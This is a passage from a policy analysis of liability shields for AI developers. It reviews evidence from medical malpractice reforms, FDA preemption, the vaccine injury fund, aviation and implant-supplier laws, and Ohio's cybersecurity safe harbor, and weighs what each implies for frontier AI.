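Delaware's treatment of conflicts of interest suggests that the developer should bear the burden of proof. Directors who stand to gain at their shareholders' expense lose the presumption in their favor. A developer that keeps the revenue from a release while outsiders bear most of the risk is in a similar position, although Delaware's rules concern only conflicts within the company. Something like enhanced scrutiny would therefore fit better than the business judgment rule. The developer would have to show, from records made before the release, that it had informed itself and that its decision was reasonable given the danger to other people.

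## Doctors: treatment guidelines and higher thresholds for liability

American states have already given doctors several of the protections that legislators now propose for AI developers, including a defense for following guidelines and a higher threshold for liability. Few other fields offer such good natural experiments, in which a legal change happens to sort people into groups much as a researcher would.

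Jurors in an ordinary negligence case ask what a reasonable person would have done, but in a medical malpractice case they usually compare the doctor with other doctors, so the standard of care is customary practice. *Medical Malpractice* (1993), a report by GAO, the agency that investigates for Congress, explains that expert witnesses tell the court what the custom is. A doctor treating a patient therefore doesn't know exactly which standard a court would apply later.

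### Defensive medicine

Defensive medicine is the use of tests, consultations and procedures mainly to protect doctors against malpractice claims. Some doctors also refuse high-risk patients for fear of lawsuits. An unnecessary scan is like the wasteful $15 million measure in the worked example.

Estimates of the waste vary widely. The American Medical Association put it at $15 billion for 1989. A widely cited later report put it at $210 billion a year, though Waxman, Greenberg and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care*, note that this may be too high. In one survey they cite, 70% of the doctors who responded said they often practiced defensively. In another, emergency doctors in Massachusetts estimated that 30% of their CT scans and 19% of their MRI scans were defensive.

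Doctors' own estimates of how much the threat of lawsuits affects their decisions are weak evidence. The same scan can reassure the patient, protect the doctor and find a tumor, and a doctor who resents lawsuits may overstate their influence. Observing what doctors do when the threat shrinks is more informative.

### Maine writes guidelines into law

In 1990 Maine's legislature created a safe harbor for doctors in anesthesiology, emergency medicine, and obstetrics and gynecology who followed treatment guidelines, and it added radiology a year later. Committees in the four specialties chose 19 guidelines, mostly from national medical societies, and the state's licensing boards adopted them as regulations. From January 1992, a participating doctor could raise compliance with a guideline as an affirmative defense, and the guideline would establish the standard of care without expert testimony.

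One guideline covered neck X-rays. Emergency doctors usually X-ray a crash victim's neck before removing the collar, whatever the examination shows. Studies had found that a conscious patient with no neck pain or neurological signs almost never has a neck fracture. The guideline specified when an X-ray was needed, so that a doctor who skipped an unnecessary one would have a legal defense.

Guidelines like this accept a small risk. GAO describes a study of 1,500 skull X-rays, which found that doctors could have avoided 435 of them by X-raying only patients with certain symptoms, but would have missed one fracture. A jury would hear only about the patient with the missed fracture, while a committee writing a guideline can consider all 1,500.

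The Maine Legislature's *House Amendment to S.P. 782, L.D. 2023* let doctors or their employers introduce the guidelines as a defense. If the doctor didn't, the patient's lawyer could not use them to show that the doctor had been careless. Ignoring a guideline therefore carried no new legal risk, which is probably the main reason patients' lawyers opposed the bill.

The project could start in a specialty only if at least half of the state's doctors in that specialty joined. *Maine shields physicians from malpractice charges* reports that 90% of anesthesiologists, 93% of emergency doctors, 96% of obstetricians and more than 97% of eligible radiologists enrolled. Some doctors who didn't enroll told GAO they didn't believe the guidelines would protect them. A leading malpractice insurer in the state had raised the same concern in a letter to its members.

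The legislature extended the project to eight years and then let it expire. No doctor used the defense in court during that time. One reason is that the guidelines covered very little of medicine. A supporter later guessed that they applied to no more than 1 or 2% of malpractice cases. Emergency doctors, for example, had only two guidelines, one on neck X-rays and one on transferring patients between hospitals.

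Defense lawyers had foreseen part of the problem, warning that nobody could write a guideline broad enough for the profession to accept and narrow enough to match the facts of a particular lawsuit. A regulator approving a drug or device considers one product, but a guideline must fit thousands of different patients. The lawyers also worried that jurors would dislike a doctor who seemed to work from a checklist. Lawyers and insurers largely chose which defense to use, and they had little wish to test an untried law on appeal.

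The defense could still have discouraged lawsuits even though it went unused. Maine requires a panel to hear malpractice claims before trial, and a unanimous finding against the patient can be used as evidence later. Malpractice lawyers expected the guidelines to matter most at this stage, but GAO had found no example of this by September 1993.

Nobody knows whether Maine's doctors ordered fewer unnecessary tests. GAO tried to find out and reported in *Maine Practice Guidelines* (1995) that it lacked the data. The state's main malpractice insurer kept its records in six incompatible systems, doctors recorded diagnoses and procedures inconsistently, and many other things could have affected the number of tests. A state that wants to learn from a safe harbor for AI developers should decide what to measure before the protection begins.

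### Replaying Oregon's old lawsuits

Kachalia, Little and colleagues (2014), in *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety*, examined malpractice claims that closed in Oregon between 2002 and 2009 and asked how the claims would have ended if the state had protected doctors who followed guidelines.

According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medical Malpractice Safe Harbor*, the safe harbor defense would have changed the outcome in the doctor's favor only 1% of the time. The trade publication Healthcare Dive gives a lower figure of three claims out of 970.

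The low figure makes sense, because a guideline defense changes a result only if a guideline covered the treatment, the doctor followed it and the patient won money anyway. Guidelines apply to only a minority of claims. Doctors who followed one can already argue that their treatment matched accepted practice, and the safe harbor doesn't help those who departed from it.

The study's title points to the main limit of this method, which is that replaying old claims assumes doctors would have treated their patients the same way under the new rule. If the prospect of protection persuaded more doctors to follow guidelines, some injuries and the lawsuits over them would never happen. That might well be the main benefit of a guideline defense, but old claims can't show how many doctors would respond. Doctors in Maine could have responded, but the state had no usable records.

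### Gross negligence in the emergency room

Texas raised the threshold for emergency doctors' liability in 2003, and Georgia and South Carolina did so in 2005. Georgia and South Carolina required patients to prove gross negligence, and Texas required "willful and wanton negligence". According to Waxman and colleagues, lawyers treat the two standards as equivalent. Under typical interpretations, a patient must show that the doctor actually knew serious injury was likely and went ahead with "conscious indifference". That is close to recklessness, the threshold in Illinois's SB 3444, so these three laws are the best available test of how people behave under such a rule.

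Emergency doctors, like AI developers, often have to make decisions with incomplete information, though they have much less time.

Waxman and colleagues studied 3.87 million emergency visits to 1,166 hospitals between 1997 and 2011. The visits came from a random 5% sample of patients in traditional Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over. The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare each of the three states with neighboring states that had not passed such laws. They adjusted for patients' age, sex, race and diagnosis, and for lasting differences between hospitals.

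They measured whether doctors ordered a CT or MRI scan and whether they admitted the patient to the hospital, both of which emergency doctors themselves had called defensive. Admission can cost ten times as much as the emergency visit. They also measured the total charge for the visit. The table shows the estimated effect of each law, with the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, in parentheses.

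| State | Share of visits with a CT or MRI scan | Share of visits ending in admission | Average charge per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | +0.2 points (−1.2 to 1.6) | 0.0 points (−0.9 to 0.9) | +1.2% (−1.4 to 3.8) |
| Georgia | +0.6 points (−3.3 to 4.5) | −0.2 points (−1.2 to 0.9) | −3.6% (−6.2 to −0.9) |
| South Carolina | 0.0 points (−0.9 to 1.0) | −0.2 points (−4.0 to 1.4) | +1.2% (−2.2 to 4.6) |

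Only the charges in Georgia clearly fell. Georgia's law, unlike the others, also required patients to prove their case by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than usual. That might explain the drop, but scans and admissions in Georgia did not fall with it. With nine outcomes tested, one may also look significant by chance, and Waxman and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals in different states may have changed their billing practices in different ways.

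The results for scans are precise enough to contradict what doctors reported in surveys. About 22% of the visits involved a scan. If 19% of those scans had been purely defensive, the lower of the Massachusetts estimates, and the laws had eliminated them, the share of visits with a scan would have fallen by about 4 percentage points. None of the three intervals includes a drop that large. Smaller reductions remain possible, especially in Georgia.

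Emergency doctors may not have realized how well the laws protected them, but Waxman and colleagues reply that doctors who distrust a gross negligence rule would probably distrust a guideline defense too, as some did in Maine. Legal risk also fell substantially. After Texas's 2003 reforms, which limited pain and suffering damages in other specialties too, malpractice claims fell by 60% and payments by 70%.

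Waxman and colleagues conclude that legal risk influences doctors less than doctors believe. Scanning may be the easiest course in an emergency room because it is customary, doctors dislike missing things for reasons unrelated to lawsuits, and nobody loses money on it. The study didn't cover younger patients, who might have been treated differently after the reforms.

The study also didn't measure medical errors or patients' health, so its figures wouldn't show whether doctors became more careless after the laws passed while ordering just as many scans. For AI, this gap matters more than the study's results. The three laws didn't produce the savings supporters expected, and they took away most claims from patients injured by ordinary carelessness. It is unknown whether they also caused more injuries.

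### Patients who can't sue at all

Active-duty American service members can't sue over negligent treatment by military doctors in military hospitals. Family members and retired service members who are treated negligently in the same hospitals can sue, and all three groups can sue over negligent treatment in civilian hospitals.

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these differences to estimate what happens when doctors face no liability. Military and civilian hospitals differ in many other ways, so comparing active-duty patients in the two would not isolate the effect of liability. Because the families can sue in both places, the difference in their treatment shows the effect of those other factors.

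Suppose, with invented figures, that the average stay for an active-duty patient costs $9,000 in a military hospital and $10,000 in a civilian one. For family members, the figures are $9,500 and $10,000. Military hospitals are therefore $500 cheaper for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. The other $500 of the active-duty difference, or 5%, is the estimated effect of immunity.

This comparison could still mislead if, for example, the sickest service members tended to choose civilian hospitals. Frakes and Gruber therefore also studied closures of military hospitals, which moved many active-duty patients to places where they could sue, regardless of their preferences.

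NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary of an earlier version, reports that hospital treatment was about 5% lower by both methods. The records covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. Patients who could not sue received 22% less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no sign that these patients were more likely to die or return to the hospital.

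They call the spending result "suggestive", and the evidence on health is also inconclusive. Active-duty patients are healthier than most people and few of them die, so a modest decline in the quality of care could go unnoticed. Military doctors are also more likely to be on a salary, so they may have less to gain from ordering a test.

Immunity had the opposite effect on childbirth. Frakes and Gruber (2020), in *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices*, found that doctors performed more cesarean deliveries and treated mothers more intensively when the mothers couldn't sue. They again found no measurable harm to patients. They could also compare births by the same mother, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between women who gave birth in different places.

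Liability therefore doesn't always push doctors to do more. A doctor who worries about being sued presumably prefers the option that is easier to defend in court. That may mean ordering an extra scan in some cases and avoiding surgery in others. An AI developer under legal pressure would also lean toward whatever was easiest to defend, which might not be the safest option. For example, it could run a well-known test instead of a more revealing one that no other company uses.

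Frakes and Gruber conclude that fear of lawsuits "is a key determinant of medical treatment patterns", while Waxman and colleagues think doctors overestimate its influence. Their results conflict less than these conclusions suggest. The 5% drop in spending that Frakes and Gruber found is real but modest, and it came from removing liability altogether, whereas emergency doctors in Texas still faced an occasional lawsuit. Payment may matter too, because civilian hospitals earn more by doing more, which gives their doctors less reason to cut back when legal pressure eases. Neither study tested that explanation directly.

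### From local custom to a national standard

In the remaining natural experiment, states changed what the law expected of doctors but kept the threshold for liability at ordinary negligence. Many states once judged doctors by the customs of their own area, so a rural surgeon only had to match other surgeons nearby. Over time, states dropped this rule and began to compare doctors with others nationwide.

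*The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (Frakes 2013) found that after states switched from local to national standards of care, the gap between state and national rates of use for various treatments and diagnostic procedures shrank by 30 to 50%.

Suppose that doctors nationwide perform an operation on 20 of every 100 patients with some condition. After the switch, the rate would fall to between 25 and 27 in a state where it had been 30, and rise to between 13 and 15 in a state where it had been 10. Factors that affected all doctors in the same way, such as new technology or rising medical spending, can't easily explain movement in both directions. Because states switched at different times, Frakes could also compare those that had switched with those that hadn't.

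A later study, *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?* (Frakes et al., 2015), found that county surgery rates moved toward national rates after the switch, and that rural counties moved more. That fits the explanation, since rural doctors had probably been the least familiar with national practice.

The main doubt is whether the change in law caused the change in medical practice. Judges and legislators may have adopted a national standard because medicine was already becoming more uniform, as doctors trained in similar ways and read the same journals. If that trend happened to speed up when a state switched, it would look like an effect of the law. States switched at different times, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

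Convergence also doesn't always improve care. A national standard helps patients in a state that had too few operations, because doctors there will perform more. But if doctors across the country operate too often, the standard spreads that mistake to states that had avoided it.

### Which matters more, the threshold or the standard?

Raising the liability threshold to gross negligence left scans and hospital admissions almost unchanged, while replacing the local standard of care with a national one closed a third to a half of the gap in treatment rates. This is good evidence that changing what the standard requires affects doctors more than changing how far they must fall below it to be liable.

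The figures aren't directly comparable, though, because Frakes's percentages describe the gap between state and national rates, not the total amount of care. In a state whose rate was 10% above the national one, closing 30 to 50% of the gap would change treatment by only about 3 to 5%, roughly the size of the military result. Changing the standard therefore changed treatment more than the gross negligence laws did, but not clearly more than full immunity. The gross negligence laws are much closer to what legislators have proposed for AI.

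Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena (2015) reached a similar conclusion about the quality of care. They studied caps on damages and similar reforms using clinically validated measures of quality, and estimated that existing liability rules improve quality only modestly. They think this may be because malpractice law holds doctors to the customs of their own profession. They found evidence that doctors respond more when the clinical standard itself changes.

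A doctor who follows customary practice will usually win a lawsuit, whether the damages would be $100,000 or $10 million. Raising damages or lowering the threshold for liability makes it more important to meet the standard but gives doctors little reason to exceed it. If most doctors already meet the standard, neither change will affect their behavior much. They react when the standard itself changes and their usual practice no longer meets it.

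Maine wrote new standards into law and nobody could find an effect, so it seems to be a counterexample. But a doctor who ignored Maine's guidelines risked nothing, while one who kept to local habits under a national standard could lose a lawsuit for it. The missing data make it impossible to say whether that difference explains the results. Still, a legislature that wants guidelines to change behavior has some reason to let injured people cite them too. The guidelines would then protect developers that follow them and serve as evidence against developers that don't.

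### Setting a standard for AI

AI has no equivalent of the medical profession's national custom, because there are only a few frontier developers and each writes its own frontier AI framework. A court that judged a developer by what its competitors do would rely on a few companies that might all be too lax. SB 3444, which let each developer write its own standard, resembled a local custom rule that treats every doctor as a separate locality.

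Going by Frakes's results, a common standard would probably make developers' practices more alike. That would make the public safer only if the standard was good, and a good standard is much harder to write for AI than for medicine. The skull X-ray researchers could count how many fractures their rule would miss. Nobody has a similar count for AI, because researchers have no group of several thousand would-be attackers to compare with and without a model's help. Guidelines for biological testing would have to rest largely on expert opinion and indirect measures, such as how well a model answers questions about viruses. The company with the inconclusive biology tests could follow such guidelines perfectly and be just as unsure whether its model was dangerous.

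The way Maine chose its guidelines also shows a risk for AI safe harbors. Specialists made up two-thirds of each committee, because doctors would have rejected rules written by outsiders. The guidelines had to suit every hospital in the state, so the committees avoided any that required expensive technology. A committee of AI developers would have a similar reason to leave out tests that only the richest developers could afford.

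Developers could also respond to a higher threshold more strongly than emergency doctors did. An extra scan earns a hospital money, so its doctors had no financial reason to stop ordering it when the threat of lawsuits faded. An extra safety test, by contrast, costs a developer money and may delay a product. If fear of liability is one of the few commercial reasons to run the test, removing that fear could lead developers to test less.

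Evidence from military medicine suggests that AI developers protected from liability might cut testing first, since diagnostic tests fell by 22% among patients who couldn't sue. Those patients seem to have been no worse off, which suggests that many of the tests had little value. Nobody can yet tell which of an AI developer's safety tests have little value. It would also be hard to notice that a developer had dropped an important one. Frakes and Gruber could look for extra deaths in a large hospital system's records, but a developer could release models for years before a disaster revealed what the missing test would have found.

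## Makers of drugs, devices and aircraft: approval and time limits as shields

Following safety regulations, including those for drugs, is usually evidence of care but not a full defense. Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2010), in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*, note that a company that breaks Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules is extremely vulnerable in court, while courts treat compliance as only a minimum.

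Since the 1970s, Congress and some states have limited the liability of makers of medical devices, drugs, vaccines, implant materials and small aircraft. Most of these limits relied on a partial substitute for lawsuits, such as a regulator's review or a fund for the injured.

### Devices that the FDA has approved

Until 1976, federal regulators reviewed drugs before sale but could act against a medical device only once it was on the market, as Rabin and Picard (2019) explain in *Reassessing the Regulation of High Risk Medical Device Cases*. Under the Medical Device Amendments of that year, the riskiest devices, such as implanted defibrillators, need premarket approval, which requires scientific evidence that they are safe and effective. The statute also forbids states to impose safety requirements that differ from the federal ones or add to them. This overriding of state law by federal law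 is called preemption.

In 1996 a Medtronic catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure on its label. Riegel sued under New York law, but in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 that the catheter's premarket approval barred his claims. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, the ruling blocks, among other claims, strict liability and negligence claims over design, testing, manufacturing and labeling where they would impose requirements beyond the federal ones. A patient can still sue a company that broke the federal requirements, for example by departing from the approved design.

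Justice Scalia's opinion treated a damages award for bad design as a kind of state regulation. He thought jurors were poorly placed to regulate design because they see the injured patient but not the patients the design helped.

How well approval shields a maker from lawsuits depends on how thorough the review was. Most moderate-risk devices reach the market by a shorter route, in which the maker shows only that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The Supreme Court put the average review at 1,200 hours for premarket approval and 20 hours for the shorter route. In 1996 the Court let patients sue over a device that took the shorter route, because the FDA had not really examined that device's safety.

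### Approved drugs, with and without a shield

A year after *Riegel*, the Court refused drug makers similar protection. Diana Levine lost part of her arm after a clinic injected the nausea drug Phenergan by a risky method and the drug entered an artery. The label warned about this danger but didn't rule out the method. The manufacturer, Wyeth, argued it could not be liable for a label the FDA had approved.

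In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for Levine by 6 to 3. Much of the difference comes from the wording of the statutes. According to the law firm Spilman Law, the rest of the federal drug and device statute has no general clause like the one for devices. But the Court also noted that Wyeth could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA's permission. The company would have had a defense with clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the change. The Court added that drug makers know more about their products than the FDA does, especially once patients are taking them and new risks emerge.

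Michigan had taken the opposite approach in 1995. Under its law, a drug that had FDA approval and carried its approved label was not defective, so patients could rarely sue the maker. The law made exceptions for companies that had bribed officials or withheld important information from the FDA. In 2004, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan held that patients could use the exception for withheld information only if the FDA itself had found the wrongdoing. Regulators seldom make such findings, so few patients could use it.

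Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 and later agreed to a $4.85 billion settlement fund for patients who had suffered heart attacks or strokes. Michigan's law generally stopped that state's patients from bringing such claims. The legislature repealed the shield in 2023.

Michigan's shield probably did little to change how carefully companies made drugs. The state has about 3% of the country's population, and a company sells the same drug with the same label in every state, so it would still face lawsuits from the other 97%. The main effect was therefore to deny compensation to patients in Michigan. A single state's shield for AI developers would work in much the same way, because a developer usually releases one model nationwide.

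### Did approved devices become less safe?

*Riegel* applied nationwide, so it could have changed companies' behavior. Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. After 2008, lawsuits over devices with premarket approval fell relative to lawsuits over high-risk devices that had taken the shorter route.

*Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020) found that approvals in high-risk product categories rose after the ruling, compared with low-risk ones. Patients may have gained useful devices that the fear of lawsuits had held back, or companies may have become more willing to sell dangerous ones. Doctors' treatment patterns also changed in a way that suggests the ruling shifted liability from manufacturers to doctors.

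Neither result shows whether approved devices injured more people. Companies' reactions to being sued provide some indirect evidence. Galasso and Luo found that during a mass lawsuit, which lasted about seven years on average, a defendant was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device in the same category. Applications recovered after the suit ended, and patenting did not slow.

Devices that companies introduced during and after these lawsuits also seemed safer. A smaller share of the reported problems with them involved injury or death, and the companies filed more safety-related patents during the suits. The researchers didn't know how many patients used each device, so fewer reports might partly reflect lower use. Still, the results suggest that blocking lawsuits makes devices somewhat less safe.

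In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied established types of device, such as ventilator tubing, that the FDA had moved into its lowest risk class. Their makers no longer needed FDA clearance, but they also lost a legal defense based on having it. Relative to similar devices whose class had not changed, reported hospitalizations fell by 61 to 71%. Deaths fell by 40 to 70%, though that estimate is less certain.

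The improvement was concentrated among larger companies, which can't easily escape a large judgment by going bankrupt. In 2015 the FDA also relaxed its rules for some devices whose makers had no legal protection to lose, and the safety of those devices did not change. Both findings suggest that greater liability caused the improvement.

These were low-risk products whose faults people already understood. Rogers also estimated how the effect varied with how long a type of device had been on the market. For devices that moved into the lowest class, the share of reported problems that were serious tended to fall only if the type had been on the market for more than about 63 years. For devices that moved from high to moderate risk, the threshold was about 30 years. The estimates are rough, but frontier AI models are only a few years old, so the study is weak support for relying on lawsuits alone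 to keep them safe.

Horvath argues in *Medical Device Dangers* that the threat of lawsuits also gives manufacturers a reason to produce information about risk, which is expensive to gather and which patients, doctors and insurers rely on them to provide. This incentive works against companies' temptation to avoid studies that juries might later hold against them.

Injured people also need information before they can sue. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let the makers of about 100 types of device report problems to an unpublished database. Galasso and Luo found that public reports made lawsuits more likely, but the 5.8 million unpublished ones did not. California's SB 53 similarly exempts AI developers' reports of serious safety incidents from the state's public records law, so victims may never see them.

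### Vaccines and the compensation fund

In the 1980s, parents filed many lawsuits over the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). Philipson and colleagues cite an estimate that liability accounted for up to 90% of the vaccine's price. The estimate compared its price with that of a vaccine without the pertussis component, the part that was cheap to make but had attracted the lawsuits.

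Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986 because it feared that manufacturers would leave the market. The program began in 1988. People who think a covered vaccine injured them must apply to a federal fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, before they can sue. Applicants don't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. If their injury is on an official list and began within the listed time, the program presumes that the vaccine caused it. The fund pays $250,000 for a death and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, with no such limit on medical costs. Applicants who reject the result can still sue, but in 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that the 1986 act bars claims that a vaccine should have had a safer design.

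Vaccine prices had risen rapidly along with the lawsuits, and Philipson and colleagues found that prices fell after the program began. They found no evidence that vaccines became less safe.

They explain this with a model in which a product with safety level s costs the company c(s) to make and d(s) in expected legal costs. Extra safety raises c and lowers d, so the threat of lawsuits leads the company to add safety until adding more would cost more than it saved. But the FDA also sets a minimum. Suppose lawsuits alone would lead a company to make a vaccine that seriously injures one person in 100,000, and the FDA allows no more than one in a million. The company has to meet the FDA's limit whether or not anyone can sue. Lawsuits then only raise the price, so some people go without the vaccine.

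The argument holds only if the regulator's minimum is stricter than the standard lawsuits would produce and the regulator checks that companies meet it. Philipson and colleagues apply the argument only to matters the regulator reviews, so they would still allow suits over fraud. Vaccines are also a favorable case because companies test them on thousands of people before sale. Even so, serious injuries are rare, so a small increase might have gone unnoticed.

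The model also assumes that the product can harm only the people who use it. If users knew how dangerous it was, they would pay less for it, and the company would have a reason to make it safer even without lawsuits. This doesn't work when a product harms strangers, because customers don't bear the risk. Liability therefore matters more for AI catastrophes, which can harm people who never used the product, than for vaccines, even if buyers are well informed.

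### Old aircraft and careful pilots

Small private aircraft last for decades, and until 1994 their manufacturers could be sued over any plane they had ever made. Lawsuits grew in the 1980s while sales collapsed, and Cessna and Beech stopped making small planes. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended manufacturers' liability for planes with fewer than 20 seats once the planes were 18 years old.

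The act mostly limits lawsuits by people who chose to get into the plane. People on the ground and passengers being flown for emergency medical treatment can still sue over an old aircraft. Manufacturers also lose the protection if they knowingly hid safety information from the aviation regulator.

Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the law to test whether people take more care when they can no longer sue. A shield usually changes the behavior of both the manufacturer and the customer, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Here the manufacturer had designed and built the plane at least 18 years earlier, so only the owners and pilots could change their behavior in response.

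Their reasoning starts with how the loss from a crash is divided. Let L be that loss and s the share the manufacturer pays. An owner who takes a precaution that lowers the probability of a crash by p gains p × (1 − s) × L, and a manufacturer that does the same gains p × s × L. Suppose a crash costs $2 million and the manufacturer pays half. A precaution that costs the owner $1,500 a year and lowers the yearly risk by 0.1 percentage points prevents $2,000 in expected losses, but the owner gains only $1,000 and won't take it. If the manufacturer pays nothing, the owner gains the full $2,000 and takes the precaution. But the manufacturer then has no reason to spend anything on safety, so it mattered that the design was already fixed.

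Their 2008 working paper used the federal aircraft registry and accident records from 1982 to 2003. They drew a sample of 20,000 planes, half of which had been in an accident, and weighted the results to match the whole fleet. They compared planes over and under 18 years old before and after the law, and estimated that losing the right to sue lowered a plane's yearly chance of an accident by about 11%, from 0.74% to 0.66%. That would mean about 150 fewer accidents and 58 fewer deaths a year.

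They ran several checks:

- Planes that turned 18 after 1994 also had about 9 to 12% fewer accidents once they passed that age.
- When the researchers pretended that the law had passed in 1987, they found no drop.
- Comparing only planes aged 17 and 19 gave a drop of about 15%, but it was not statistically significant.

Tabarrok's blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) puts the reduction in the published version at 13.6% and attributes it largely to modest decreases in the amount and type of flying. In the working paper, the share of planes in active use fell by about 5%, and night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by 67% from a low level. Pilots also became more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans, although the data on these precautions came only from planes that had crashed. To limit this problem, the researchers looked separately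 at crashes that investigators blamed entirely on the weather, which should be closer to a random sample of flights.

The study can't show how the time limit affected the design of new planes, because it deliberately compared planes whose designs were already fixed. Manufacturers can still be sued during a plane's first 18 years, so they still have good reason to be careful.

The liability that the law removed may have made flying more dangerous. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) reports that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and attributes a 90% fall in sales of new planes to those expenses. Owners kept flying old planes, which raised the accident rate by an estimated 25 to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some people also bought homebuilt planes, which crash more often. The estimate depends on how much of the fall in sales was due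 to liability, since recession and high fuel prices in the early 1980s probably contributed too.

### Suppliers of implant materials

Vitek made jaw implants using a polymer from DuPont. When the implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont instead because it could pay. Suppliers of silicone faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. Suppliers earned very little from implants relative to their other business, so many stopped selling materials to implant makers, including makers of products that had caused no trouble.

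Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation*, measured the damage by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose problems might have discouraged inventors for other reasons. In a 2019 version of the article, implant patents fell by 36% after 1990 compared with the other devices. The decline occurred among small and large companies and for both minor and important inventions, but was smaller for the six largest companies. Applications to the FDA for new implants also fell.

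American companies' implant patents also fell compared with those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials from suppliers abroad. This is good evidence that the shortage of materials caused the decline, because a loss of confidence in implants would have affected both groups. Polymer patents did not fall, even at DuPont, which had plenty of other customers.

Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. That figure doesn't subtract the cost of any injuries the devices might have caused.

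In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which exempted from liability companies that supplied materials but did not design or make the implants. Implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo call this part of their analysis illustrative because they did not try to estimate the law's effect precisely. Patenting didn't rise above its normal level afterward, which suggests that some inventions were lost rather than delayed.

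The 2019 version names AI as a field where the same thing could happen, since large suppliers sell general-purpose inputs to many small companies that might go bankrupt after an accident. A frontier developer could decide that selling to hospitals, for example, wasn't worth the risk of lawsuits over a startup's faulty diagnostic tool. But a frontier developer designs the model, tests it and can change it, so it can prevent far more of the harm than DuPont could, which didn't design the implants and knew little about how they would behave in a patient's jaw. The 1998 exemption fits companies that sell chips or data storage to AI developers much better than it fits the developers.

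### Which of these does AI have?

As of December 2026, AI has almost none of the arrangements that justified these shields.

| Who got the shield | What it relied on | Does AI have an equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of approved devices | A regulator's detailed review of the product | No, only bills that would require one |
| Vaccine makers | FDA review and a fund for the injured | No |
| Makers of old aircraft | Owners and pilots who could prevent crashes | Partly, for harm to customers |
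| Suppliers of implant materials | A manufacturer that remained liable, and FDA review | Partly, for companies that supply developers |

No American regulator has to approve a frontier model before release. If Congress required approval, any liability shield based on it should depend on how much the regulator could learn. The FDA can ask for a clinical trial that counts injuries. Officials reviewing an AI company's inconclusive biology tests would have only the same weak evidence as the company, so their approval would be a poor reason to deny victims compensation.

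Approval is also harder to apply to a product that keeps changing. A company needs the FDA's permission to make a significant change to an approved device, and AI developers update their models frequently. To keep up, a regulator would probably want a shortcut for models similar to earlier ones, like the substantial equivalence route for devices. The Supreme Court didn't think that route justified a shield. As with Phenergan, the developer would be the first to learn about new dangers after release, so any protection should end if it ignored them.

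A compensation fund would be easier to create than a reliable approval process. It would also address a weakness of negligence law, since victims of an AI-assisted attack might be paid without having to prove what the developer did wrong. But the vaccine fund pays for a fairly predictable number of injuries each year, while AI catastrophes may be rare and enormous. If there were a 1% chance each year of a $10 billion disaster, a tax that raised $100 million a year would cover the average cost. But if the disaster came in the fifth year, the fund would have only $500 million, and the government would have to lend or pay the rest.

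A flat tax would also cost a careless developer no more than a careful one. In the vaccine program, the FDA's standards limit how careless a manufacturer can be. Without a strong regulator, an AI fund would need to charge developers according to the danger of their models, and so would face the same problem as an insurer setting a premium.

Some users of AI can protect themselves, much as pilots can. A business that deploys an AI agent can limit the files it may open and the money it may spend, and the business might take more care if it could not sue the developer. The aircraft evidence therefore gives some support to a shield against claims by such customers, but none to a shield against claims by strangers. Victims of a biological attack could not take precautions comparable to staying home at night or retiring an old plane, so taking away their right to sue would not make them any safer.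 Congress apparently recognized this when it let people on the ground keep their claims.

### Ohio's cybersecurity defense

Ohio's Data Protection Act, which took effect in November 2018, offers a shield that depends on none of these arrangements. When criminals steal personal information and the victims sue a company for poor security, the company has an affirmative defense against tort claims if its written cybersecurity program reasonably conformed to a recognized framework. The accepted frameworks include several from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the international ISO 27000 standards. Companies that must follow federal security rules for health or financial data can rely on those rules instead.

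The Ohio law is probably the closest existing law to a shield for AI misuse. In both data breaches and AI misuse, a criminal does the harm, the company's alleged fault is weak safeguards, and the victims may never have dealt with the company. The law also limits protection for obsolete safeguards, because a company has to catch up within a year when its framework changes to stay protected. The size of the security program can depend on the company's resources and how sensitive its data is, so a small shop doesn't need the same defenses as a bank.

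Like other safe harbors that depend on reasonableness, the defense gives a company little certainty in advance and is unlikely to end a case early. It covers only tort claims, but victims of data breaches often sue for breach of contract as well. Its value also depends on the quality of the frameworks. Security specialists have revised theirs over many years in response to thousands of real attacks, and AI safety standards have no comparable record.

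There is very little evidence about whether the Ohio law works. Few if any published court decisions have depended on the defense, and the same was true of Maine's treatment guidelines. Nobody seems to have compared breaches or security spending in Ohio with those in other states before and after 2018. Such a study would be hard because a company with better monitoring discovers more of its own breaches, and a national company usually has one security system for customers in every state. Several other states have copied the idea anyway. Connecticut's 2021 version protects a company only from punitive damages, so victims can still recover their losses. There is no good evidence that this version has improved security either.

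## Three decisions by AI developers tested against the shields

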